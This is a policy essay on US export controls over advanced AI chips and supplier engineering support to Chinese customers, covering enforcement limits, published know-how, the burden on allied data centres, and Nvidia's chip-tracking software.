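Officials already have trouble controlling chips, which they can count, and an engineer's advice over a video call leaves nothing physical to inspect. Singapore's Megaspeed International provided computing power to Chinese companies from Southeast Asian data centres, and American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and was still being criticised in November 2026 for imposing restrictions so late, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

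The small number of suppliers makes enforcement easier. American toolmakers began withdrawing engineers from China within a week of the October 2022 rules, because a few large companies had much to lose. Nvidia also keeps records of its support, as the House committee's letter about DeepSeek showed. A rule could require suppliers to log visits, remote sessions and custom code for large clusters, and to show the log on request. The rule would cover a supplier's employees but not former employees working as consultants, unless the restrictions on US persons applied to them.

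The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994) found that the Commerce Department already had limited money and staff for checking buyers before and after a sale, and had planned and carried out the checks poorly. The remote-access rule leaves much of the checking to data centres, foundries and chip exporters, which must investigate who owns their customers. If the department can't check what these companies report, adding a log of engineers' visits would only give it more records it can't check.

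### Advice that anyone can download

A licence for support can't cover what the supplier or anyone else has already published, and published code now includes many of the methods behind DeepSeek's efficiency. Controls should therefore count only what an engineer's help adds to what a competent team could find for free. For a common problem on a common chip, that help may save a few days' work.

Limits on support might even spread know-how. If Nvidia couldn't send an engineer to a large Chinese customer, it could publish a tuning guide that answered the same questions, and the regulations would not control it. Every other company could then read the guide, including some that Nvidia would never have visited. Nvidia couldn't as easily publish a diagnosis of one customer's failing cluster, so the limits would mainly restrict support for unusual problems at very large scale, where engineers'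 help is worth most.

### The cost to other countries

The Office of Technology Assessment thought export controls against weapons proliferation work only if other supplying countries cooperate, since the United States is the only producer of very few of the relevant technologies. It preferred a general presumption against controls that the United States imposes alone, with reports to Congress on the costs of any exceptions. It also thought controls can't stop a determined country, but can raise its costs and allow time for other measures.

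This advice applies less to AI chips than to chipmaking machines, because American companies design most of the advanced AI chips sold abroad. A limit on application engineers would therefore have little direct effect on allies, whereas a limit on servicing lithography machines mostly affects the Netherlands and Japan.

The remote-access rule puts much of its burden on other countries. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers chips more likely than usual to be diverted. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*), so a Malaysian data centre has to wait for a licence that an American rival in the same country doesn't need. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions. If these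 countries come to see the rule as protection for American cloud companies, they will have less reason to help enforce it, and without their help BIS can do little about chips that have already left the United States.

### What a supplier sees

An engineer who tunes a customer's program knows roughly what the customer is training and how large the model is. If the supplier withdraws its engineers, it loses this information, and so does any government that might ask for it. Renting preserves the most information, since the data centre's operator can see which customer used how many chips and when. After a refusal, the American side gets none.

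How useful it is for suppliers to see their customers' work depends on what they do with what they learn. The monthly reports that American computer companies filed from the Soviet bloc in the 1970s apparently got little more than spot checks. Nvidia's engineers worked with DeepSeek, but apparently no one in Washington learned much from it until the House committee obtained the records.

Software can replace part of what an engineer on site would see. At the end of November 2026 Nvidia said it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. If the Chip Security Act passes, some such tracking will be required by law. An official can use tracking to confirm that 760 chips are in the right data centre. Tracking is much less likely to show who is using the chips, how well they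 run or what the model is for. An engineer in the building might notice these things within a week.
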